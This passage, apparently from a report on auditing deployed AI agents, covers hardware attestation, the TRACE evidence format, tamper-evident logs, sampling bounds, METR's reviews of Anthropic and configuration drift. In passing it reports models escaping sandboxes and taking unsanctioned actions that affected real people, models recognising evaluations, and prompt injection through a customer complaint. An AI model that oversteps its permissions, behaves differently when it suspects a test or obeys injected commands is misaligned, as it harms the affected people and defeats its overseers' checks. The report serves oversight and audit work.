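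The gateway's proof covers only one of the retailer's five controls. The retailer could also put the order system and the system that issues credentials in TEEs, but somebody would then have to approve a new measurement for each software update. Measurements also cannot show that the duty manager can stop the agent within 60 seconds.

### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a standard format for recording this kind of proof. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation, which will provide neutral governance, announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE had contributed the format. The backers know the hardware well, but several sell the chips or cloud services that a company would need to produce the records.

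*TRACE v0.1* (2026), a developer preview from June, includes a sample record for an imaginary payments agent, which is close to what the retailer would need:

| Part of the record | What the sample contains | What it could tell the retailer's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's name | Which agent the record is about |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Which model the retailer meant to use |
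| Runtime | An AMD platform and a measurement | Which software the protected machine loaded |
| Policy | A hash, a version number and the mode "enforce" | Which rules applied, such as the two permitted hosts |
| Data class | "Confidential" | How the retailer classified its data |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Whether a list of tool calls is the original one |
| Build provenance | A hash and the name of a build tool | How somebody produced the software |
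| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict, "affirming" | Whether that verifier accepted the evidence |
| Transparency | An entry in a public registry | Whether the record was in the registry by a given date |

A signature covers the whole record, but the hardware measures only the loaded software. The other parts, such as the label "Confidential", are only as reliable as the software or person that supplied them. An outsider who doesn't have the policy can't tell from its hash what it allows, so a company could produce a valid record showing that it enforced version 1.2.0 of a policy that allowed everything.

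The first version of TRACE supports Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor used for AI. Its developers plan to add other graphics processors. TRACE mostly combines existing standards. Its record uses the Entity Attestation Token, a format for signed claims about a device or its software, and it takes the roles of the parties from the Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture.

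The sample has a time stamp but no field for a verifier's random number, so it looks more like a record of a past event than a response to a verifier's current request. The time stamp also illustrates why verifiers need to check freshness. It converts to 23 June 2025, a year before the date in the sample's registry entry. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a program that checked signatures and not dates would miss it.

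Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that OPAQUE used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for TRACE, saying that written policies and sandbox configurations "do not, by themselves, prove which controls remained in force". This is true, but the break-in is an awkward example because, if OpenAI had approved the flawed software that its models escaped through, the measurement would still have matched the approved value. A record of what the models did might have helped investigators, but only if the models' actions passed through the software that kept the record.

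TRACE would have been more useful in the cases involving Irregular, but only if the approved value had come from Anthropic's "no internet access" policy and not from Irregular's own settings.

It is too early to tell how widely companies will use TRACE. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in ten weeks, though automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Nvidia has a related product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring, according to Jadhav (2026) in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. An auditor would have to ask whether a company had switched on the hardware monitoring.

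### Lists of parts and logs that show tampering

A measurement identifies software but doesn't describe it. For a description, an auditor can use a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. One for the refund agent could list the exact model version, the program that runs the agent's loop, that program's libraries, the three tools, and hashes of the instructions and settings. The retailer would sign the list so that nobody could edit it without detection. TRACE's model entry draws on AI versions of the two main bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX.

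An ordinary list describes what should be in the software, but a running program can load other components. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) extends both formats with details of the running environment and any drift from the original. One module reconstructs the original environment, another watches for changes, and a third assesses whether a known vulnerability matters in that environment. The third is useful because, according to a figure cited in the paper, about 95% of vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product.

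"Agentic" in the paper's title refers to these modules, which follow fixed policies and don't learn. In the paper's tests on data-analysis work, the system captured the components in use better than established tools did. It would need adapting to list a language-model agent's instructions, tools and permissions.

The retailer could link the readable list to the measurement by making its software reproducible, so that anyone who builds it from the same source code gets identical files. An auditor could then inspect the source, build the gateway and calculate the expected measurement without relying on the retailer's value. Pogorelec reports that, according to OPAQUE, two independent builds of the development kit for its Weight Custody Manifest matched across 5,948 files, which suggests that this is achievable.

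Logs also need protection from the company that keeps them. The retailer's logging control stops the agent from deleting an entry, but one of the retailer's administrators might still delete the record of an embarrassing refund before an audit. A proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, criticizes operator-controlled logs of agents' actions for the same reason. It calls for records that an independent party holds and outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

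A tamper-evident log links its entries by hashing each one together with the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to". If someone alters entry 4,000 in a log of 10,000, the hash of that entry and every later one changes. The retailer could simply recalculate them all, so it also has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider from time to time. If it did this every hour, it could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

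TRACE's registry arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one remains. A company can then use about 20 hashes to prove that a record belongs to a registry of a million, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. The company doesn't have to reveal the other records, which matters if they concern customers.

Neither structure reveals a refund that the order system never logged. The IETF proposal is meant to make omissions detectable, but the retailer can already detect missing refunds well by comparing its records with the bank's list. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers records of agents' conversations and builds on the RATS architecture. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than standards.

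### Knowing which agent acted

Even a perfect log is of little use for tracing actions if several programs share one key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the refund agent shared a key with a stock-checking program, an auditor might not be able to tell which one had paid a customer.

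Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity. Suppose the retailer runs 200 copies of its refund agent before Christmas. All 200 share a model identity, because they use the same weights, and an agent identity, because they have the same instructions and tools. Each copy also has its own workload identity, which distinguishes it from the others, and a delegated identity, which records that it acts with the retailer's permission.

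Workload identity is the most mature of these. A system called SPIFFE issues short-lived certificates to running programs after checking some of their properties, and Otsuka and colleagues rate it ready for use. They rate OAuth, a common way to grant one program limited access to another, only partly adequate because it doesn't handle long chains of delegation between agents. They also warn that a workload certificate authenticates "the container and not the content". The certificate can show that copy 57 sent a refund request, but not that the refund was deserved.

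NIST has so far mostly asked questions. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware, how agents could keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intent, and how to link those actions to a human's authorisation. The retailer needs an answer to the last question for refunds above $200. Its log should prove that a named employee approved the refund, rather than an agent using that employee's account.

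Booth and colleagues suggest that a demonstration might use standards such as SPIFFE, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol. They limit the project to agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. For example, if a shopper used their own agent to deal with a retailer's agent, the project wouldn't cover the shopper's agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, which runs the project, has published a summary of them, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". In a blog post based on the responses, NIST urges organisations to build on existing identity standards and warns against reverting to outdated practices. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,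 2026), followed on 27 October. A law could refer to these documents, but an auditor couldn't yet pass or fail a company against them.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if the retailer attests all of its systems and every check passes, the approved configuration has no limit on total refunds. Attestation is good at catching a change that an engineer made and forgot about, but it can't catch a bad decision that somebody approved.

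The proof also covers only the protected machine. Forough and colleagues stress that protecting one part of an agent's system doesn't automatically protect the rest, and they place outside tools and storage wholly or partly beyond the protected boundary. If the retailer sent its emails through an outside company, that company could start copying them to a third party without changing any hash on the retailer's side. The retailer could ask the company for its own attestation, but the company might depend on further suppliers.

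A verifier also cannot use a hash to predict what the model will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so confirming an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour. For example, a customer's complaint reaches the agent after the hardware has measured the software. If the complaint contains a hidden command and the agent obeys it, the next attestation will look the same as the last one.

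The retailer has a more basic problem proving which model it uses, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The TRACE sample includes a hash of the weights of an Anthropic Claude model, but a customer who rents such a model never receives the weights, so it can't calculate the hash. The retailer can prove only that its software requested a particular version by name. If the provider changed the weights but kept the name, the retailer's evidence would stay the same.

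The provider could solve much of this by running the model in a TEE and answering challenges itself. Nvidia's H100 can extend the protection to the memory of the graphics processor, which does most of the model's computation. The retailer could then compare the measured weights with a hash published by the provider or, preferably, by an outside evaluator. With an open-weight model, the retailer could hash the weights itself. Either approach would show that the model was the same one that somebody had tested, but not that the tests were any good.

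#### Old evidence and old settings

The random number in the fourth step prevents a machine from reusing an old answer. But even a new answer may soon be out of date, so a verifier also has to decide how often to request another.

In a rollback attack, someone reloads an old version that was once approved. Suppose version 3 of the gateway's settings allowed a third host, and the retailer removed it in version 4 after finding a security problem. The signature on version 3 is still valid. If the verifier checks only that the head of infrastructure signed the file, an attacker can reload version 3 and pass, even with a fresh answer. The verifier therefore needs to keep a current list of approved hashes and remove version 3 from it. The same applies to the chip's built-in software, since an old release may contain known flaws.

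Someone could also replace stored data with an older version. If they restored last night's copy of the order system's database, the system could lose its record of this morning's refunds and pay them again, even though the program and its settings would both match their approved hashes. To prevent this, the retailer needs a record outside the database, such as a counter that can only go up.

#### Trusting the chip maker

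Every check described so far relies on a key inside a chip and on the maker's certificate for that key. An attacker who extracts the key can sign any measurement. Pogorelec points out that a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as an authorised one, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. The maker can revoke a key, but only after learning of the theft.

The risk of physical tampering depends on who has the machine. A retailer that rents a server in a large data centre would find it hard to tamper with the chip, but one that keeps the server in its own back room has enough time to do it and is also the company being audited. An auditor should probably give more weight to evidence from a machine that the audited company can't physically reach, though that means trusting the data centre's owner instead.

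Testing the software doesn't remove the dependence on hardware. The Weight Custody Manifest has 91 public test cases, but Pogorelec notes that they run on synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors. Passing all 91 shows that the code follows the specification, but not that a particular chip is genuine or that its key is still secret.

Purely cryptographic methods could avoid much of this reliance on chip makers, but Forough and colleagues estimate that they are 100 to 10,000 times slower. A model's reply that now takes five seconds would take about eight minutes to 14 hours. For now, anyone who wants this kind of proof about a large model has to trust a few hardware companies.

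### What a regulator could ask for

The hardware is fairly common. A 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, found that 18% of organisations already used this kind of protection in production and another 57% were testing it. But these figures cover all kinds of computing, and buying a protected machine is much easier than producing evidence that an outsider can interpret.

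Regulators have no standard bundle of evidence to request. Forough and colleagues found no broadly established framework that combines hardware protections into a complete system for agents. They describe attestation results, records of origin and proofs of freshness as raw material that someone must still turn into audit evidence. They also list compliance with the EU's AI Act and its digital resilience rules for finance among six open problems.

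The survey dates from May 2026, three months before the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, which is now an obvious candidate for part of such a bundle. For the refund agent, a TRACE record would need to come with a readable copy of the settings, the signed list of components, the approver's name, the current list of approved hashes, and a way to compare the log with the bank's records. A regulator who received only the record would have a valid signature over a set of hashes but couldn't tell from it which hosts the agent can reach or how much it can refund.

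## How an external auditor would examine an agent deployment

Somebody has to turn evidence such as signed hashes and settings files into a conclusion that a customer or regulator can use. Suppose the retailer hires an outside auditor in June to examine its refund agent. The firewall rule that the engineer switched off in March is still off, and nobody has noticed. Between 1 March and 31 May the agent paid about 60,000 refunds.

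The auditor and the retailer first agree on the scope (what the auditor will examine) and the criteria for judging it. The scope covers the refund agent, its machine, the firewall, the order system and the system that issues credentials. It leaves out the model provider's servers because the auditor has no access to them. The criteria are the retailer's five controls and its refund policy.

A convenient scope can produce a flattering result even if the auditor does everything else well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which people take a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. They describe four kinds, and the retailer could run into all of them:

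- The auditor examines a harmless chatbot that gives shop opening hours, and nobody examines the refund agent.
- The auditor tests a copy of the agent whose settings differ from the live ones.
- The model and the order system each pass their own tests, but together they let someone with a fresh credential take $18,000 in 15 minutes.
- The customer chat is secure, but anyone in the office can log in to the computer that controls the firewall.

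To avoid missing an agent, the auditor can ask for a list of every agent the retailer runs and compare it with the list of credentials, since an agent without credentials can't do much harm.

### Comparing approved settings with running ones

The auditor reads the approved configuration and then collects the running settings from each machine, or watches an employee collect them. A screenshot isn't enough, because it could come from another machine or another month. If the retailer used remote attestation, the auditor could do part of this remotely. For long texts such as the agent's instructions, the auditor only needs to compare hashes.

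| Setting | Approved | Running in June |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The pinned version | Same |
| Instructions | The approved text | Same |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, email | Same |
| Outgoing connections | Two hosts | Any address |
| Credential lifetime | 15 minutes | Same |
| Approval limit | $200 per order | Same |

This table clearly shows that the firewall is open, and its history shows that the change was made on 11 March. The firewall also stopped logging outgoing connections that day, so the auditor can't tell whether any customer's data left.

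### How many clean records are enough?

Without sampling, a short program can check whether every order that received more than $200 has a named approver, and how long every credential lasts. The auditor needs a sample for questions that take judgement, such as whether the customer was entitled to the money under the retailer's policy.

If a share p of refunds break the policy and the auditor reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

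(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The 3/n approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true violation rate were above 3/n, a sample of n records would contain no violations less than one time in twenty. So 300 clean refunds support a rate below 1%, 3,000 support one below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 support one below 1 in 10,000. At two minutes each, reading 30,000 refunds would take one person 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who found one would need around 47,000 records to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

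The retailer can probably accept a rate of 1 wrong refund in 1,000, which would mean 60 over the three months. A person approves any refund larger than $200, so the agent could lose at most about $12,000 on those 60. Reading ten times as many records to rule out most of that loss would cost more than it saved. In this example, the auditor therefore reads 3,000 refunds and finds no violation.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't reassuring for a model that can hack. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about 1 in 23,500, so Anthropic could have truthfully claimed a rate below 1 in 10,000. An auditor who read 30,000 of those runs at random would still have had about a 24% chance of missing all six. Common failures are much easier to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting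 real people and organisations in 9 of UK AISI's 43 test runs. An auditor who read ten of those 43 runs at random would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the nine.

The 3/n rule holds only if the records are independent and representative, and the reviewer recognises any violation in them. Each of these conditions can fail for an agent. Suppose the 30,000 records consist of 300 batches of 100 near-identical complaints, and the agent treats every complaint in a batch the same way. The auditor has effectively seen 300 cases, so the bound is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

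A sample also can't represent records missing from the list it is drawn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed the transcripts behind its fourth incident, and that it found them while assembling material to share with METR. Finding them this way is a decent argument for outside audits. The refund agent's auditor can check for gaps by comparing the log with the bank's list before drawing the sample.

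If the reviewer catches only a share d of violations, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). With 30,000 clean records and a reviewer who catches 80%, it is 1.25 in 10,000. This matters most when the reviewer is an AI model. Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Nobody reviewed the other 98%, so the result depends on how much the first search missed. The auditor can estimate d with planted violations, which can also be used to test a monitor.

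### Live tests on a model that suspects a test

The auditor then runs the five tests in the retailer's specification. All ten outside addresses respond, so the network control fails. The old credential stops working, the large refunds wait for a person, and the order system rejects the attempt to delete a log entry. The duty manager stops the agent in 41 seconds.

None of those results depends much on the model. But the auditor may also want to know how the agent behaves when a customer tries to trick it, which requires sending it invented complaints. These can look artificial if, for example, the customer has no order history or the order number is too tidy. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves with real customers.

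Such suspicion is now very common in frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Take the worst case, in which a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Only the other 4% of tests then carry any information, so 30,000 clean tests are worth 1,200 and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. In general the bound becomes

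3 / (n × (1 − s)),

where s is the share of tests that raise the model's suspicion. With s at 0.96, an auditor would need 750,000 clean tests to get back to 1 in 10,000. Even that assumes that the unsuspicious 4% resemble real work, which they may not.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic for a refund agent. The 96% comes from tests of a frontier model's alignment, and a model that considers that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily act differently. It could also behave worse in a test. In the summer's incidents, the models described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning and attacked anyway, so a refund agent might be more careless with money it thinks is fake. The auditor doesn't know the size or direction of the error.

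Checking a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being evaluated helps only when the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

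Real records avoid most of this problem because real customers wrote the complaints, but they contain only the tricks that customers happened to try. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of evidence and report the results separately, rather than add 3,000 real refunds to 3,000 invented ones and report a bound of 1 in 2,000.

### Findings and the opinion

Auditors commonly write up a finding in four parts: what should have been true, what was true, why the two differed, and what could result. In the firewall finding, the agent's machine should have been able to reach only two hosts, but from 11 March it could reach any address. An engineer had switched off a rule while fixing a fault, and no one tested the firewall afterwards. Anyone who took over the machine could have sent customer data anywhere.

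The missing limit on total refunds breaks none of the five controls, but the auditor should still mention it.

An opinion also needs a level of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that nothing came up to suggest a problem. Reasonable assurance takes more work and lets the auditor state positively that the controls met the criteria. If most controls pass and one fails, the usual result is a qualified opinion, which is favourable except for the stated failure. For the refund agent, a short one with reasonable assurance could read:

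> We examined the retailer's refund agent against its five written controls and refund policy for the period 1 March to 31 May 2026, and ran live tests on 9 and 10 June. In our opinion, all the controls except the network control met the criteria, as follows. The credential and approval controls worked as written throughout the three months, and the log matched the bank's and mail server's records for the same period. In our June tests, the agent could not alter the log, and the stop switch worked within 60 seconds. The network control failed. From 11 March until our tests, the agent's machine could reach any internet address, and the retailer kept no record of those connections, so we cannot say whether customer data left through them. We read 3,000 randomly selected refunds and found none that broke the refund policy, which gives us 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds in the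 period did so. We give no opinion on whether the five controls are enough; for example, nothing limits the total that the agent can refund in an hour. We also give no opinion on the model provider's systems, on how the agent would respond to attacks outside our sample, or on any later change to its configuration.

The dates differ between controls because the evidence differs. Logs can show how long credentials lasted in April, but the auditor saw the stop switch work only once. An opinion that said only "The agent's controls are effective" would be easier to read but would leave out these differences. The retailer might also be tempted to put only the second paragraph on its website, so the auditor's contract should require the retailer to publish the whole opinion or none of it.

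### A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits for the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The audit would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

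The proposal, from January 2026, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
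| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
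| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company; hardware checks; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy parties as suspicious of each other as two governments checking compliance with a treaty.

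Companies reasonably worry about such deep access, since a leaked model or security plan could do real harm. Under the proposal, which adapts safeguards from other industries, auditors could work on site with monitored computers, or only a few members of the team could see the most sensitive files, as happens when one company considers buying another. The company also shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them.

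These prices would be far too high for a shop's refund agent, and most of the demands don't apply to a company that has never trained a model. But it still matters how much of a conclusion rests on the company's word. The refund audit meets AAL-2's standard of evidence in this respect, because the auditor read the settings and logs directly. Like an AAL-2 audit, it would probably fail to catch determined fraud, such as a manager running a second agent with credentials from a system the auditor didn't know existed.

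### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's review of that argument is a useful real example because its terms are public. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

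The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

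So the reviewers agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. METR (2026) had done something similar in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence in any case, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anyone who read only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would miss this, just as a reader of the refund opinion could miss the firewall.

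The August review falls short even of AAL-1 by the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, since AAL-1 includes testing a model. METR has since gained much better access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

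The deeper access came with heavier redaction. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Any auditor's contract should include that right, so that readers know where they are relying on the auditor's judgement alone.

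*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She is right about that kind of risk, but her objection applies much less to auditing configurations, since people have known how to test a firewall, for example, for decades.

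### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't one, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that accountants with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but the objection about authority still holds, because a company could end the arrangement after a review it disliked.

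In ordinary commercial audits, including SOC 2 and AIUC-1, the company being audited also pays the auditor. AIUC's insurance business creates further conflicts of interest. The AICPA has raised a concern about templated SOC 2 reports. A template saves time on standard wording, but it can also supply the list of controls and the description of the tests. The retailer's report might then describe an ordinary online shop and never mention the agent. A buyer can check for details specific to the company, such as which ten addresses the auditor tried, because a report without any is of little value.

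A randomised experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence that how auditors are paid and assigned matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the others and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent team repeated some measurements, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more for accuracy.

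Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. A second team can also measure the true level of pollution, whereas whether five controls are enough is a judgement with no true value to measure. Still, most of the refund audit resembles the factory case, because another tester can try the same firewall or read the same 3,000 refunds. Suppose a central body repeats one audit in ten, and an auditor skips the network test in 20 audits but reports a pass. If a repeat always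 exposes the false pass, the chance of catching that auditor at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for lenient auditors, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR and AIUC, though the proposals would restrict those organisations too.

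Enough people could probably audit business agents like the retailer's. An accounting firm knows how to draw samples and write opinions, and it could subcontract the live tests to a security company. A trade body or regulator could collect a fee from every company that runs such agents, assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from those fees. This could give a complicated agent to an auditor who doesn't understand it, so the list would need categories.

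Frontier companies have far fewer auditors to choose from. METR ran a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Drawing lots among three or four organisations would do little to stop a company from getting to know its auditor. Government institutes such as UK AISI could add a few more candidates and don't depend on the companies for income, but they would have to compete with them for staff.

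## How long an attestation stays valid when the configuration changes

The auditor's opinion on the refund agent did not cover later changes to its configuration, which the retailer could make as soon as the next morning. Configuration drift is any difference between the running configuration and the one that somebody approved or audited. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, lists settings, installed software, privileges and running processes among the things that often drift. The refund agent's firewall drifted on 11 March, and nobody found out for 90 days.

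### Why agents outrun periodic audits

An ordinary refund program follows the same rules until an engineer installs a new version. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent is different because the text it reads can redirect it. If a customer service manager changes its instructions from "refund damaged goods" to "refund goods that the customer describes as damaged", the agent may start paying many more people, although no engineer has changed the software.

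Other changes start outside the retailer. Forough and colleagues note that agents work across pipelines that no single party fully controls. The model provider might retire the pinned version, forcing the retailer to move to a new one. The order system's supplier might update the refund tool, which used to return money only to the card that paid, so that it accepts any bank account number. The tool's name and the hash of the retailer's settings file would stay the same, but the agent could now send money to anybody.

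Singh and colleagues argue that testbed results don't extend beyond the hardware, software, workload and environment tested. Taken literally, that would end the refund agent's attestation 96 times a day, because its credentials expire every 15 minutes. An attestation therefore needs to state in advance which changes end its validity.

### Sorting changes to the refund agent

An attestation should lapse when a change increases the maximum harm the agent could do. If the limits stay the same but the agent might behave differently within them, or a control might have stopped working, a retest is enough. A change that the approved configuration already allows needs only a log entry.

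| Change | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall allows a third host | Void | The agent can reach a system that the auditor never considered |
| The agent gains a fourth tool, or the refund tool accepts any bank account | Void | The agent can take a new kind of action |
| The approval limit rises from $200 to $2,000 | Void | Each unapproved mistake can cost ten times as much |
| The retailer adopts a new model version | Retest | The 3,000 refunds in the auditor's sample came from the old model |
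| Someone rewrites the instructions | Retest | The agent may decide cases differently |
| An engineer installs a security patch on the firewall | Retest of the network control | The patch may have reset a rule |
| The system issues a new credential | Log entry | The approved configuration requires it |
| The approval limit falls to $150 | Log entry | The agent can do less than before |

An auditor could let each finding lapse separately instead of voiding the whole opinion. Adding a third host, for example, undermines the finding on the network but not the finding that credentials expire on time.

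The row for a new model is the most debatable. Models can behave very differently in the same surroundings, as Anthropic found when it ran newer models in its replica of the Mythos 5 incident. But the refund agent's five controls are outside the model, so they would also limit a model that behaves worse. If the agent's only safeguard were a sentence in its instructions, a new model should void the attestation.

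Running more copies of the agent would need only a log entry if the retailer had capped total refunds. Without a cap, 200 copies with a credential each might be able to pay out 200 times as much in 15 minutes as one copy could, so adding copies should void the attestation.

### How much of the time does an attestation apply?

Suppose an attestation binds one exact configuration, changes arrive at random every d days on average, and a review comes every T days. The chance that nothing has changed t days after a review is e^(−t/d). Adding up those chances over the T days until the next review gives an expected d(1 − e^(−T/d)) days of cover. Dividing by T gives the share of time covered:

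(d/T)(1 − e^(−T/d)).

The middle column below uses one change a week, so d = 7. The right-hand column assumes that the attestation covers a permitted range of settings and that only one change in 20 falls outside it, which makes d = 140.

| Time between reviews | One exact configuration | A permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 36% |
| 90 days | 8% | 74% |
| 30 days | 23% | 90% |
| 7 days | 63% | 98% |
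| 3 days | 81% | 99% |
| 1 day | 93% | Over 99% |

With a yearly review, an exact attestation would usually be out of date within a couple of weeks. Even with the quarterly retests that AIUC-1 requires, it would be out of date more than 90% of the time. During that time, nobody independent has checked the configuration the agent is running, though the agent may still be safe.

The formula assumes that changes are independent and arrive at a steady rate. Real changes often come in bunches, which raises cover a little. If the retailer always made its changes in pairs, a pair would arrive every 14 days on average and yearly cover would double to about 4%. The formula also assumes that nobody reverses a change before the next review. A daily check could miss a firewall that an engineer opened at ten and closed at four the same day, so the retailer still needs a log of changes.

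The most generous assumption is that each review takes no time, catches everything and leaves the agent covered again. An automated check can spot an unfamiliar configuration hash in seconds, but somebody has to restore the old settings or test the new ones. If this work takes three days each time, and nothing else changes meanwhile, with daily checks the agent is covered only about two-thirds of the time instead of 93%.

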